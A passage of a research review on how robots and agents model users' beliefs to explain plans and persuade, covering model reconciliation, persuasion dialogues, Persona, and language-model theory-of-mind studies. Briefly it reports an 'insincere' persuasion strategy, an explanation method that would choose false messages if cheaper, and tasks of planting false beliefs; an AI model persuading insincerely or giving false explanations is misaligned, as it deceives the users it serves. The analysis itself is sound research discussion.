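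Vasileiou and colleagues tested the algorithm with *k* = 200 against the deterministic one on planning problems, scheduling problems and randomly generated logic problems. To create each user, they removed between 10% and 50% of the agent's statements and deleted parts of an equal share. Deleting part of a statement can create a false belief. For example, "the corridor is blocked or the door is open" might become "the corridor is blocked". Each run had a limit of 500 seconds. These are the totals over the five levels of difference between agent and user:

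| Problems | Solved, deterministic | Timed out, deterministic | Solved, probabilistic | Timed out, probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 121 | 67 | 132 | 55 |
| Scheduling | 156 | 17 | 156 | 17 |
| Random | 129 | 31 | 102 | 57 |

The average times for solved problems, in seconds, ranged as follows across the five levels:

| Problems | Deterministic | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 67–84 | 60–90 |
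| Scheduling | 34–60 | 22–37 |
| Random | 4–30 | 0.5–12 |

The probabilistic algorithm was faster on scheduling problems and solved more planning problems. Its average time on planning problems was longer at four of the five levels, though Vasileiou and colleagues report that it was faster on the problems both algorithms solved. The extra problems it solved may have been harder, which would have raised its average.

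It solved 27 fewer of the random problems. Its low average times on these problems are misleading because they exclude the ones on which it timed out. The bottleneck was finding the most probable worlds, which is hardest when the agent's and user's statements contradict each other a lot. This is worrying because the method is meant to resolve such disagreements.

Adding probabilities can save time because the search covers fewer statements. In a related test in which the agent explained its conclusions without a user model, raising *k* from 1 to 200 cut the average time from 82 to 45 seconds on planning problems and from 80 to 37 seconds on scheduling problems.

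Because the weights were random, the "most probable" worlds didn't reflect what any user was likely to believe. The paper also doesn't report the gain or power of the explanations the algorithms found. The study had no human participants, so the results show that the method is feasible on many problems of this kind, but not that people would understand its explanations better than those of the deterministic algorithm.

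### Telling people what the robot is doing

A test with people exists for a measure that closely resembles the first term of explanatory gain. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, consider a robot that has to describe its plan to someone who doesn't know its goal. The robot keeps a distribution over the plans, goals and beliefs that the person may attribute to it. It then chooses the actions to mention that most increase the probability of the true combination. If π is the robot's plan, *s* is its actual goal and beliefs, and *o* is what it says, the information gain is

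IG(o) = log P(π, s | o) − log P(π, s).

This is the log of the ratio of a probability after the message to the same probability before it, like the first term of explanatory gain. The thing being explained is now the robot's whole plan and state of mind. There is no second term, so the robot gets no bonus for contradicting the user.

Suppose a person thinks the robot has one of four equally likely plans. Mentioning an action that appears in only one of them identifies the plan and gains 2 bits (log₂ 4), while mentioning an action common to all four gains nothing. A false statement about the plan rules out the true one, so its gain is minus infinity.

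Persiani and Hellström asked 10 participants to guess a warehouse robot's goal in 12 scenarios. The robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants chose among three possible goals or said they didn't know. They saw the robot's actions one at a time, either in plan order, in reverse order, or with the most informative first. In one scenario, the plan-order version began "I will navigate to the central corridor", while the informative version began "I will grab a red circle".

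With the informative order, participants were right 85% of the time after hearing roughly a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. To reach the same accuracy, they needed half the plan with the reverse order and almost all of it with plan order. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.04 and p = 0.0014), though the sample was small.

The result gives some support to choosing statements by how much they raise the probability of the truth. The participants didn't know the goal, as the robot's model assumed, and had no mistaken beliefs to give up. The study therefore doesn't test the retraction term, which contributes most of the gain in Vasileiou and colleagues' examples. Much of the benefit may also come from the simple rule of mentioning the goal first. In separate computer tests on six planning domains, reverse order was as informative as the chosen order for the first tenth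 of the plan, because the last actions usually reveal the goal.

### Putting a price on each change

The most direct successor to the 2024 framework is *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025). It gives each change to the user's model a cost and looks for the lowest-cost explanation, instead of using explanatory power. It also makes the agent model probabilistic, so the agent no longer has to treat its own beliefs as certain. Both models are written in ProbLog, a programming language that combines probabilistic facts with ordinary logical rules.

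In one example, the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to rain and 0.7 to the sprinkler having run, and it knows that either would make the grass wet. The user assigns rain a probability of 0.3 and doesn't know about the sprinkler. The agent can make one change, raising the user's probability of rain to 0.7, or two changes, adding both the sprinkler and the rule that sprinklers wet the grass. If all changes count equally, the agent tells the user about the rain.

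To decide whether the two sides disagree, the method compares the most probable single scenario in which the grass is wet with the most probable one in which it is dry. This can misrepresent what a user believes. Suppose a user knows both rules and thinks rain and the sprinkler each have an independent 0.4 chance. This user should then believe the grass is wet with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. But the most probable wet scenario has a probability of only 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, against 0.36 for the dry one, so the method would treat the user as thinking that the grass is dry.

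To set the costs, Tang and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations from a fictional warehouse agent and asked which one better clarified its reasoning. They recruited 128 participants and kept the data of 100. A standard statistical model for pairwise choices turned the answers into these costs:

| Change to the user's model | Cost |
|---|---|
| add a fact | 0.87 |
| change a fact's probability | 0.98 |
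| add a rule | 1.02 |
| delete a rule | 1.15 |

People liked deletions least, whereas the 2024 measure gives a bonus for retractions. The commander's belief that a fallen ceiling means a closed passage is a rule, so asking the commander to give it up would be the least popular kind of change. The preference was mild, though. Under the statistical model, people would choose adding a fact over deleting a rule about 57% of the time. The study measured which explanations people preferred, and these may differ from the ones they understood best or would accept.

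The costs don't depend on how firmly the user holds a belief. Moving a probability from 0.49 to 0.51 costs the same as moving it from 0.01 to 0.99. This removes the agent's incentive to attack firm beliefs, but also any reason to avoid them.

In computer tests, persuading a user that something is false was much harder than persuading them that it is true. The agent needs only one good argument to make a conclusion believable, but to make it unbelievable, the agent has to undermine every argument the user has for it. With 1,000 facts and 500 rules in the agent model, the optimized search took under 0.4 seconds to find the lowest-cost explanation that made a conclusion believable, usually a single change. When the goal was to make a conclusion unbelievable, most exact searches ran past the ten-minute limit. An approximate version finished in 1 to 19 seconds on average, but its explanations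 had average costs of 57 to 80, which means dozens of changes to the user's beliefs.

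## Updating the distribution during a conversation

A belief base describes a user before the conversation starts. During the conversation, the user agrees, objects or hesitates, and the agent can revise its model in response. Much of the theory for these revisions comes from research on persuasion, in which a program argues with someone and tries to predict which arguments will work.

### Modelling the person being persuaded

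*Modelling Uncertainty in Persuasion* (Hunter, 2013) gives a persuader two probability distributions over possible worlds, one for its own beliefs and one for its estimate of the other person's. The probability of an argument is the probability that all its premises are true. Participants present only arguments they find probable enough, and attack only those they find improbable enough.

In one example, a husband wants his wife to agree to buy a car. Telling her that it's red and that colour is all that matters won't work if she cares about other things. If he has a good estimate of her beliefs, he will instead say that it's economical and easy to drive. Hunter showed that starting with the arguments the other person is unlikely to attack usually shortens the dialogue, as long as the estimate is right about more arguments than it is wrong about. The persuader can't check whether the estimate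 meets this condition, because only an outside observer sees both distributions.

A persuader can also use arguments that it doesn't believe but the other person does. Hunter called this the insincere strategy and proved that it always wins if the persuader's estimate of the other person's beliefs is right about every argument, the persuader will say anything, and those beliefs don't rule out the conclusion. An accurate human model is at least as useful to a manipulative agent as to an honest one. Hunter didn't want anyone to build insincere agents, but thought that other agents should be able to protect themselves against them.

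The probabilities here describe the other person's doubts. The husband has a single estimate of how sure his wife is, not a distribution over how sure she might be. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021) report in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* that their later research also modelled uncertainty about the estimate itself.

The persuader in the 2013 paper could learn from earlier dialogues but didn't revise its estimate during one. Hunter's *Modelling the Persuadee in Asymmetric Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2015) added updates during dialogues in which only the system presents arguments. Hunter's *Persuasion Dialogues via Restricted Interfaces Using Probabilistic Argumentation* (2016) let users respond by giving possible objections on a menu scores from 0 to 1.

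Suppose the system argues that giving up smoking will be good for the user's health. The user gives 0.9 to the objection that they would gain too much weight, and 0.4 to the objection that anxiety would make them lose too much weight. Only the first score is above 0.5, so the system answers that objection by suggesting a healthy eating course. The update then sets the user's belief in the answer to 0.8 and in the first objection to 0.2. Belief in the second objection stays at 0.4, and belief in the original argument rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

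Hunter offered 0.2 and 0.8 only as indicative values. The bigger weakness is that the rule treats an argument as convincing if the user doesn't answer it, as with the eating course, which this user never commented on. The rule also makes little use of probability, because apart from the user's own scores for objections that still stand, it marks every argument in the dialogue as either believed or disbelieved, much as a fixed model would.

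### Two turns with Persona

Persona, the method of Tang and colleagues, extends this work by using the user's confidence in the agent's arguments as well as in their own. It works as follows:

1. The agent gives every possible world the same probability.
2. The agent or the user presents an argument.
3. The user states how confident they are in it.
4. The agent converts the stated confidence into a probability *p*, correcting for the way people distort probabilities.
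5. The worlds in which the argument's premises are true now share *p*, and the others share 1 − *p*. Within each group, the worlds keep their old proportions.

The paper's worked example has three basic statements and therefore eight worlds. It fits the rescue scene if *a* is "the robot should go east", *b* is "the east passage is open", and *c* is "the ceiling is sound".

The robot argues that the passage is open and that, if it is, the robot should go east. Both premises are true in two of the eight worlds. The commander's confidence is 0.6, which becomes 0.67 after the correction. Those two worlds therefore each get a probability of 0.335, and the other six share the remaining 0.33, or 0.055 each.

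The commander replies that the ceiling isn't sound and that, if it isn't, the robot shouldn't go east. In the example this argument has a probability of 0.9. Its premises are true in two of the six worlds that don't fit the robot's argument, so these two get 0.45 each. The remaining six worlds share 0.1 in proportion to their previous probabilities, which add up to 0.89. The two worlds that fit the robot's argument get 0.1 × 0.335 / 0.89 = 0.038 each, and the last four get 0.1 × 0.055 / 0.89 = 0.006 each.

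| Worlds | Start | After the robot's argument | After the commander's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| two that fit the robot's argument | 0.125 each | 0.335 each | 0.038 each |
| two that fit the commander's reply | 0.125 each | 0.055 each | 0.45 each |
| the other four | 0.125 each | 0.055 each | 0.006 each |

The update also changes beliefs that nobody has mentioned. The total probability of the worlds in which the passage is open falls from 0.78 after the robot's argument to 0.53 after the reply, although the commander's objection was about the ceiling. This happens because the passage is open in one of the two worlds that fit the reply and closed in the other, and the first update gave both the same probability. A robot that relied on this model might go back to arguing that the passage is open, when the commander may never have doubted it.

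The equal starting probabilities also favor some arguments over others. The robot's argument starts at 0.25 because its premises are true in two of the eight worlds. An argument whose premises fixed the truth values of all three basic statements would hold in only one world and start at 0.125. When the user rates an argument, the rating replaces that argument's starting value, but the starting values still influence everything the user hasn't rated.

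### Jeffrey's rule

Tang and colleagues describe step 5 as a Bayesian update. More specifically, it is Jeffrey's rule, which takes its name from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In the simplest form of Bayesian updating, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, the evidence becomes certain. Jeffrey's rule also covers evidence that is less than certain. For an argument A with new probability *p*, the probability of each world ω becomes

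P_new(ω) = *p* × P_old(ω | A) + (1 − *p*) × P_old(ω | not A).

When *p* is 1, this is the simple form.

The rule sets the argument's probability to *p*, whatever it was before. If the robot repeats its argument and the commander states the same confidence, nothing changes. The main alternative, Pearl's rule, treats each rating as a further piece of evidence and multiplies it into the existing distribution. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) suggests that Jeffrey's rule is for correcting what one believes and Pearl's for improving it. If the commander rates the robot's argument twice and each rating converts to 0.67, the two rules give these probabilities for the argument:

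| Rule | Start | After the first rating | After the second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pearl's | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Jeffrey's rule makes more sense if the rating reports what the commander currently believes, since a commander who gives the same answer twice hasn't necessarily become more convinced. Pearl's rule would be better if each rating were an independent but unreliable clue to a belief the robot can't observe directly.

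Actual ratings probably have something of both. A busy commander may click "high" without much thought, and Persona treats that click the same as a considered judgement. Its human model is a distribution over worlds, but after the correction the method treats the user's confidence in the latest argument as known exactly, so it cannot represent that a rating is doubtful and worth checking.

The order of the messages also matters. If the commander's objection had come first and the robot's argument second, with the same probabilities for each, the objection would have ended at 0.31 instead of 0.90, and the robot's argument at 0.67 instead of 0.08. The two arguments contradict each other, so no distribution can give them 0.67 and 0.90 at once, and the rule gives priority to the later one.

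That is reasonable if the commander has changed their mind, but if they are just inconsistent, the agent is discarding useful information. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* acknowledges that people's assessments may be inconsistent or biased. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* notes that sensitivity to order could be an advantage in a model of human thinking, because earlier information can prime a person's response to what follows, though people may not revise their beliefs in this way.

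### Correcting the stated confidence

The correction in step 4 draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk. It holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Persona describes each user with two numbers. The first, *s*, is the confidence they state when the underlying probability is one half, and the second, *r*, is how strongly they distort probabilities. A stated confidence σ then becomes

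*p* = ½ + ½ × ((σ − *s*) / (1 − *s*))^(1/*r*) if σ is above *s*, and

*p* = ½ − ½ × ((*s* − σ) / *s*)^(1/*r*) otherwise.

With *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, the correction changes nothing. The worked example uses *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 1.5, which turns 0.6 into 0.67. Other settings have much larger effects on the five ratings that participants could give in the study:

| Rating | *s* = 0.5, *r* = 1 | *s* = 0.5, *r* = 3 | *s* = 0.3, *r* = 3 | *s* = 0.7, *r* = 3 |
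|---|---|---|---|---|
| very low (0.1) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| low (0.3) | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| average (0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| high (0.7) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| very high (0.9) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The same rating of "average" can therefore mean that one user largely accepts an argument and another largely rejects it. This may be true of real people, but it makes the result depend heavily on two numbers the agent has to estimate from a few answers.

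The link to prospect theory is also loose. The theory is mainly about how people respond to odds, such as the chance of winning a lottery, and those odds can be compared with their responses. Here the argument has no separate probability to compare with the user's response. Tang and colleagues call *p* the "actual" probability, but also say that it represents the user's own perspective. The function may work better as a correction for how different people use a rating scale, since some choose "high" much more often than others.

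In the study, participants regularly ranked four perspectives on the topic. Persona found *s* and *r* by trying every combination of nine values for *s* and eight for *r*, then picking the pair that best reproduced a person's rankings so far. Each pair took about 0.6 seconds per participant, so trying all 72 one after another would take about 43 seconds. Tang and colleagues consider Persona fast enough for real-time use, but a user would notice a pause that long.

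The need for rankings is a bigger obstacle. The researchers needed them to check the method's predictions, but an agent in ordinary use would have to keep asking for them. A user who ranks the possible views has already told the agent much of what it was trying to infer.

### Predicting four perspectives

Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and kept the data of the 184 who passed attention and coherence checks. Participants discussed whether a fictional venue called Luminara Gardens would suit a company team-building event. In each round, an AI assistant called Blitzcrank presented an argument and the participant rated their confidence in it. The participant then chose one of three counterarguments, each with a confidence level, and ranked the four perspectives. Conversations lasted four or five rounds.

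The researchers compared five ways of predicting the rankings. Three were versions of Persona: the full version, one with the same *s* and *r* for everyone, and one with no correction. The other two were updates based on Hunter's 2015 work, the second of which also accounts for which arguments attack each other.

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the participant's and −1 if it is exactly reversed. With four items, a correlation of at least 0.75 means that the order is either perfect or has one pair of neighbours swapped. Only 4 of the 24 possible orders are that close, so a random order would succeed 17% of the time. The methods reached this level for the following percentages of participants:

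| Round | Persona | Same correction for everyone | No correction | Hunter's update | Hunter's update with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 26.1 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 39.1 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 25.0 | 26.6 |
| 4 | 40.8 | 33.7 | 38.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 46.7 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 33.7 | 35.9 |

Persona did better than chance and significantly better than both of Hunter's updates in every round. In seven of the eight comparisons in the table, the version without the personal correction accounts for more than half of Persona's lead over Hunter's updates. So most of the improvement seems to come from Jeffrey's rule and the users' ratings, with the personal correction adding a little. Even the full method missed the 0.75 level for more than half of the participants in every round.

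The evidence that Persona outperforms its own simpler versions is weaker. Its lead was statistically significant in rounds two to four, with p-values from 0.003 to 0.047. But these tests were one-sided, and three of the six results would not be significant at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test.

In round five, Persona did not significantly outperform the version with one correction for everyone (p = 0.64) or the version with none (p = 0.43). The p-value of 0.64 means that the version with one correction did slightly better on average, although Persona produced more of the very accurate predictions. For people who had already finished, the round-five results repeat those from round four.

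The personal correction did improve with more data. Values of *s* and *r* learned from the first three rounds predicted the fourth significantly better than values learned from one or two.

A second test measured how well the methods predicted which arguments participants believed most. It included only participants who had ended the conversation themselves, because the others had just two relevant arguments to rank. Persona did not significantly outperform the version with no correction (p = 0.57). Using one correction for everyone was significantly worse than using none (p = 0.001), so a correction learned from other people may make predictions less accurate.

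All three versions easily beat the rule from Hunter's 2016 paper, though that rule was at a disadvantage. It doesn't use the confidence participants expressed in the assistant's arguments, and it often assigns just 0.2 or 0.8.

### The missing comparison with a fixed model

The comparison included only probabilistic methods, and the closest to a fixed human model was Tang and colleagues' adaptation of Hunter's 2015 update. When someone presents an argument, this update sets the probability of every world that contradicts the argument to zero and moves that probability to the worlds that fit.

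One example has two basic statements, *a* and *b*, which give four possible worlds, each with a starting probability of 0.25. The agent asserts *a*, so the two worlds in which *a* is true get 0.5 each. The user replies that *b* is true and that *b* rules out *a*. Only one world fits this reply, so its probability becomes 1. After two messages, the agent has a deterministic model of the user, although the next message may change it.

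The poor results of this update are weak evidence against deterministic models in general, because the update treats the user as accepting whatever anyone has just said. Even if the commander rated the robot's argument "very low", the update would set the probability of every world that contradicts the argument to zero. A fairer deterministic model for comparison would use the ratings, for example by recording an argument as believed only if its rating is above 0.5.

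An even simpler baseline, which needs no probabilities, would predict that each person's ranking stays the same as in the previous round. Persona already uses the earlier rankings to set *s* and *r*. If participants rarely changed their minds between rounds, this baseline would be hard to beat. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of Persona's accuracy comes from having a distribution and how much from the users' answers.

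The study also doesn't show whether a better human model leads to better arguments. Tang and colleagues applied Persona to conversations that had already taken place, and they leave it to future work to generate more persuasive arguments with its models. Participants gave the conversations average scores of 3.32 out of 5 for comprehension and 3.12 for satisfaction, but these scores reflect Blitzcrank's arguments, not Persona. Participants also chose their replies from a list. An agent in ordinary use would first have to translate what people say into logic, which takes extra time and could introduce errors before the update begins.

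Hadoux and colleagues used a user model to choose a chatbot's arguments. The chatbot tried to change people's minds about whether British universities should stop charging fees of £9,000. It estimated users' beliefs and concerns partly from data about other people, and ran 1,000 simulations of how the dialogue might continue before choosing a reply. A second version chose counterarguments at random. After exclusions, the study included 126 people who had talked to the first version and 119 who had talked to the second.

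Beliefs changed significantly only among people who talked to the version with the user model, but Hadoux and colleagues tested each group separately, so this doesn't show that the groups differed. They describe the average changes as relatively close and the results as modest. They report that 55.77% of users moved in the intended direction. This matches 58 of the 104 people whose objections the chatbot had answered in full, whereas no whole number of people out of 126 gives that percentage.

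The random version also left at least one line of objection unanswered in 19% of dialogues, compared with 2% for the version with the user model. That gap can't explain the whole result, which was the same in dialogues where the chatbot had answered every objection. But random choice is a weak baseline, and a chatbot with a fixed profile of each user, listing only their most likely objection and their main concern, might have changed just as many minds.

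## Agents that keep no explicit model of the user

Persona requires someone to translate arguments into logic, and then users to rate those arguments and rank perspectives. An agent could avoid this work by keeping no record of the user's beliefs. It might instead learn to predict how people react, wait for their questions, or use a language model to simulate their point of view.

### The case for doing without a model

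The best argument for this approach is that a user's beliefs matter to an agent only if they change how the user reacts. The Fetch robot shows how much an agent can ignore. Its eight possible users differed in whether they knew the arm rule, the torso rule and the tuck effect (tucking also lowers the torso). Working through every message the robot could give shows that these eight users react in only five different ways:

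| What the user already knows | Number of possible users | Messages after which the plan looks best |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | the arm rule alone, or the tuck effect with at least one rule |
| only the arm rule | 1 | none needed, but the torso rule without the tuck effect would spoil it |
| the torso rule, with or without the arm rule | 2 | any that include the tuck effect |
| only the tuck effect | 1 | any that include at least one rule |
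| the tuck effect and at least one rule | 3 | none needed, and none would spoil it |

A robot that knew only which row a user belonged to could explain this plan as well as one that knew the user's exact beliefs. A different plan might need a different grouping of users.

Reactions are also easier to observe than beliefs. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* that because the beliefs are about the robot, users may be unable to demonstrate them by doing the task themselves. But a user who could not operate the robot can still point to the step that surprised them. And if the robot did learn a model of the user's beliefs, the model's concepts might not match the user's.

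*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) questions the premise that a robot must infer people's hidden mental states to make sense of what they do. It argues that people also establish the meaning of their behaviour by interacting. It applies the same criticism to systems that learn from data without explicitly inferring mental states, if they still treat the robot as an observer working out what someone else is doing. The criticism would therefore also apply to an agent that only predicts the user's reactions.

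*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), by contrast, argues that producing legible plans generally requires an explicit model of the observer, including the observer's possibly inaccurate picture of the robot. A plan is legible if an observer can work out the robot's goal from its actions.

Whether a robot needs an explicit model of the user probably depends on how familiar the situation is. If it has data on how hundreds of people reacted to similar plans, it can use that data to predict the next reaction. If nobody has seen this kind of plan before, it has no reactions to learn from, but a robot with an explicit model can still work out what would look odd to the user.

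### Learning which steps puzzle people

The method of Sreedharan and colleagues learns from people's reactions to single steps. A person reads some messages about the robot, watches it take a step, and says whether the step makes sense. From many such answers, the program learns a function L that predicts 1 if a step will make sense after a given set of messages and 0 if it won't. The robot then chooses the set of messages M that minimizes

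C(M) + α × (number of steps for which L predicts 0),

where C(M) is the cost of giving the messages and α is the penalty for each puzzling step.

In their example, a warehouse robot carries boxes to a chute and sometimes detours to Station 1, where it recharges and fragile boxes are inspected. A new employee doesn't understand the detour. Explaining that the station recharges the robot won't help if the employee can see that the battery is full.

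Suppose two steps of the detour are puzzling without an explanation, each message costs 1, and α is 2:

| Messages | Cost of messages | Puzzling steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| this box is fragile | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| fragile boxes need inspection at Station 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The costs are invented, but the pattern in the third row comes from a study with people. The learned function predicted that the rule about fragile boxes would be enough alone, presumably because people could infer from the detour that this box was fragile. The minimally complete explanation for the same problem was longer. Such explanations don't account for what a user can infer from the robot's behaviour, whereas a method that learns from users' reactions does so without anyone programming it to.

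The study recruited 45 people online and kept the data of 38. A decision tree, which predicts an answer through a series of simple tests, scored 0.935 in cross-validation, on parts of the data held out from training. This score is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how often people found a step sensible. If they found 90% of steps sensible, a program that always predicted "makes sense" would score 0.9.

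The study also kept differences between users small. Everyone learned the same facts about the robot and took a short test on them beforehand. The researchers wanted to know whether people with similar backgrounds would react too differently for the method to learn anything, so the result provides little evidence about users with different beliefs. The researchers also excluded seven people who found nothing puzzling on the robot's first trip. An agent in ordinary use would also encounter such people and give them unnecessary explanations.

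In simulations, each artificial user had a separate tree, trained on about 900 labelled steps in two of the domains and about 220 in the third. Few real users would label that many steps, so the method pools answers from earlier users and assumes the next user is like them.

Pooling can bring back the main weakness of a fixed human model. In the earlier example with *a* and the rule "if *a* then *b*", 40% of users lacked the rule, so saying only *a* would have a 60% success rate in the data on past reactions. A function that returns the most common reaction would predict success, and the agent would say only *a*, at an expected cost of 0.50. If the function returned the proportion instead, the agent could choose to say both, at an expected cost of only 0.20, without knowing that the rule was what some users lacked. To find that asking first has a slightly lower expected cost, it would also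 need data on how people answer the question and how they react afterwards.

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting users into several types, learning a separate function for each type, and inferring a new user's type from their reactions. The agent would then have a probability distribution over user types, which is a probabilistic human model with types in place of beliefs.

The paper also notes that the method does not require the messages to be true. If a false message removed the puzzlement at a lower cost, the robot would choose it. The developer therefore has to keep false statements off the list of messages, which is not necessary in the original form of model reconciliation.

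### A robot that waits for the question

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. The robot needs no data from earlier users. It waits until the user asks why something isn't possible, and the question reveals one of the user's beliefs. For example, someone who asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup evidently thinks the robot knows the cup is there.

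A language model picks out the object and the action in the question and compares them with the robot's own records, in this order:

1. Does the robot know this type of object? If not, it says so.
2. Is the action possible right now? If it is, the robot says so, and there was no real disagreement.
3. Has the robot located the object in the current scene? If not, it says so.
4. Is some condition for the action missing? If so, the robot names it. If not, it says that it hasn't learned the action.

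The robot uses the first check that explains the problem to estimate where it and the user disagree. It can do this without storing the rest of what the user believes.

The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot changes its own record. This drops the assumption that the agent model is correct, which makes sense for a robot whose camera often misses things. But it also lets a mistaken user give the robot a false belief.

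In three runs on each of 40 recorded situations, the system correctly explained every failure to locate an object. It was right 78.8% of the time about missing conditions and 78.1% of the time when suggesting how to move the wheelchair for a better view. Some errors came from obscure labels. The robot's label for a kitchen cabinet was "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised accuracy on missing conditions to 92.4%.

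These figures measure whether the system identified the right problem, since the researchers have not yet run a user study. The design also depends on the user noticing a problem and asking about it, but the commander in the rescue scene might order the robot to stop instead of asking.

### Helping without inferring what the person wants

An agent can also help people without explaining anything. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that doesn't try to work out the user's goal. It tries to increase the influence of the user's actions on what happens next, which the paper calls effective empowerment. For a given situation *s*, this influence is the average of

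log [P(future | *s*, user's action) / P(future | *s*)].

The ratio measures how much the user's action changes the chances of a particular future. Suppose a person is equally likely to turn left or right, but rubble blocks both corridors, so they stay where they are either way. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If a robot clears both corridors, each turn leads to a different room. The chance of reaching the left room is 1 after a left turn, compared with ½ before the person chooses, so the ratio is 2 and the person's influence, its base-2 logarithm, is 1 bit. The robot has helped without knowing which room the person wants to reach.

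The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, using a program trained to imitate human players as the user. Higher scores are better:

| Kitchen | Increasing the user's influence | Inferring the user's reward | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

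The new method did best in all three kitchens. But the assistant that inferred the user's reward (a score for what the user wants) did about as well as random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The results show that bad inference can be worse than none, but they are little evidence of how the method compares with good inference.

The method still makes assumptions about users. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, greater influence raises the guaranteed minimum of the user's average reward. The proof assumes that the user's possible goals are spread evenly over all situations and that the user follows the Boltzmann rule for noisy choices. An even spread of goals is itself a probability distribution over users, though the agent never updates it. The guarantee covers only the average over goals, so an assistant could hinder a particular goal. The paper gives the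 example of a couple who want a child, even though having one would leave them with fewer choices of vacation.

The method doesn't cover false beliefs, because it assumes the user and the assistant see the same situation. That assumption fails in the rescue scene, where a robot could clear a passage and give the commander a new option, but the commander wouldn't use it while still thinking the passage was closed.

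### Language models as stand-ins for the user

A language model might predict how someone will react even when the agent has no data from similar users. Before acting, a robot could describe its plan to the model and ask how an observer would see it. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this idea in 20 situations, including Fetch and the rescue scene, in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*. They asked whether an observer would find a plan expected, whether the observer could tell the robot's goal or next steps, and whether the plan hid the robot's goal.

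GPT-4's answers to the plain versions of these questions were close to those of 100 human participants. Verma and colleagues then added the sentence "The human observer can not see the robot acting in the environment" and a third possible answer, "Can't say". GPT-4 got only 1 of the 20 right. It also did worse when the text mentioned an irrelevant label on the robot that the observer couldn't read. The researchers concluded that the model's apparent theory of mind was an illusion.

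The result with the hidden robot is striking, but the comparison with people rests on little data. People saw this version in only one of the 20 situations, as a blurred video, and 15 of the 20 participants chose "Can't say". The written question also asked whether "you" would find "such a partial plan" legible, which a reader could take to mean "if you saw it". A third test, in which GPT-4 kept changing its answers, is weaker evidence because the results in the main text used the most random setting available.

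The GPT-4 version in this study dates from 2023, and newer models do much better on related tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave several models 14 altered versions of standard false-belief questions. A Claude model that reasoned before answering got full marks on 10, compared with 4 when its reasoning was off. GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 Mini each got full marks on 8.

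No model got full marks on any of the remaining four questions. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would come back and look on the chest. That is the right answer in the classic test, where the object is hidden, but here the flower is apparently in plain view. De Haan and colleagues suspect that such questions are hard because they require picturing the scene. A robot that made this mistake might tell the commander about an open passage already visible on the commander's screen.

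*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) sets a more active task, in which a model must give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, it could make Anna think that a clock is still in the cupboard by sending her out before moving the clock. GPT-5 (2025) succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, though its results varied more across settings. Both people and models were worse at producing false beliefs than true ones.

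In these tasks, characters believe whatever they have seen, so a model can work out everyone's beliefs by tracking who was in which room. Success shows that the model can reason from known beliefs, but a stand-in must also infer beliefs that a real user formed before the interaction.

Language models also simulate users who are easier to serve than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in customer-service conversations. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information at the start, tolerated the agent's mistakes and never got properly frustrated. Agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated ones. An agent that tested its explanations on simulated users would probably overestimate how well those explanations work.

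Simulated users also differ from real users outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks and found that they missed some common behaviours of real users and invented others. Combining pairs of simulators with different strengths was a first step toward closing the gap.

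Simulated users can also help during training. In *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a program generates a user with a detailed mental state, and a teacher model that can see this state writes the assistant's replies. A second model, which sees only the conversation, learns to imitate those replies. The finished assistant keeps no explicit record of the user's mental state, even though the replies it was trained on were written using an exact record.

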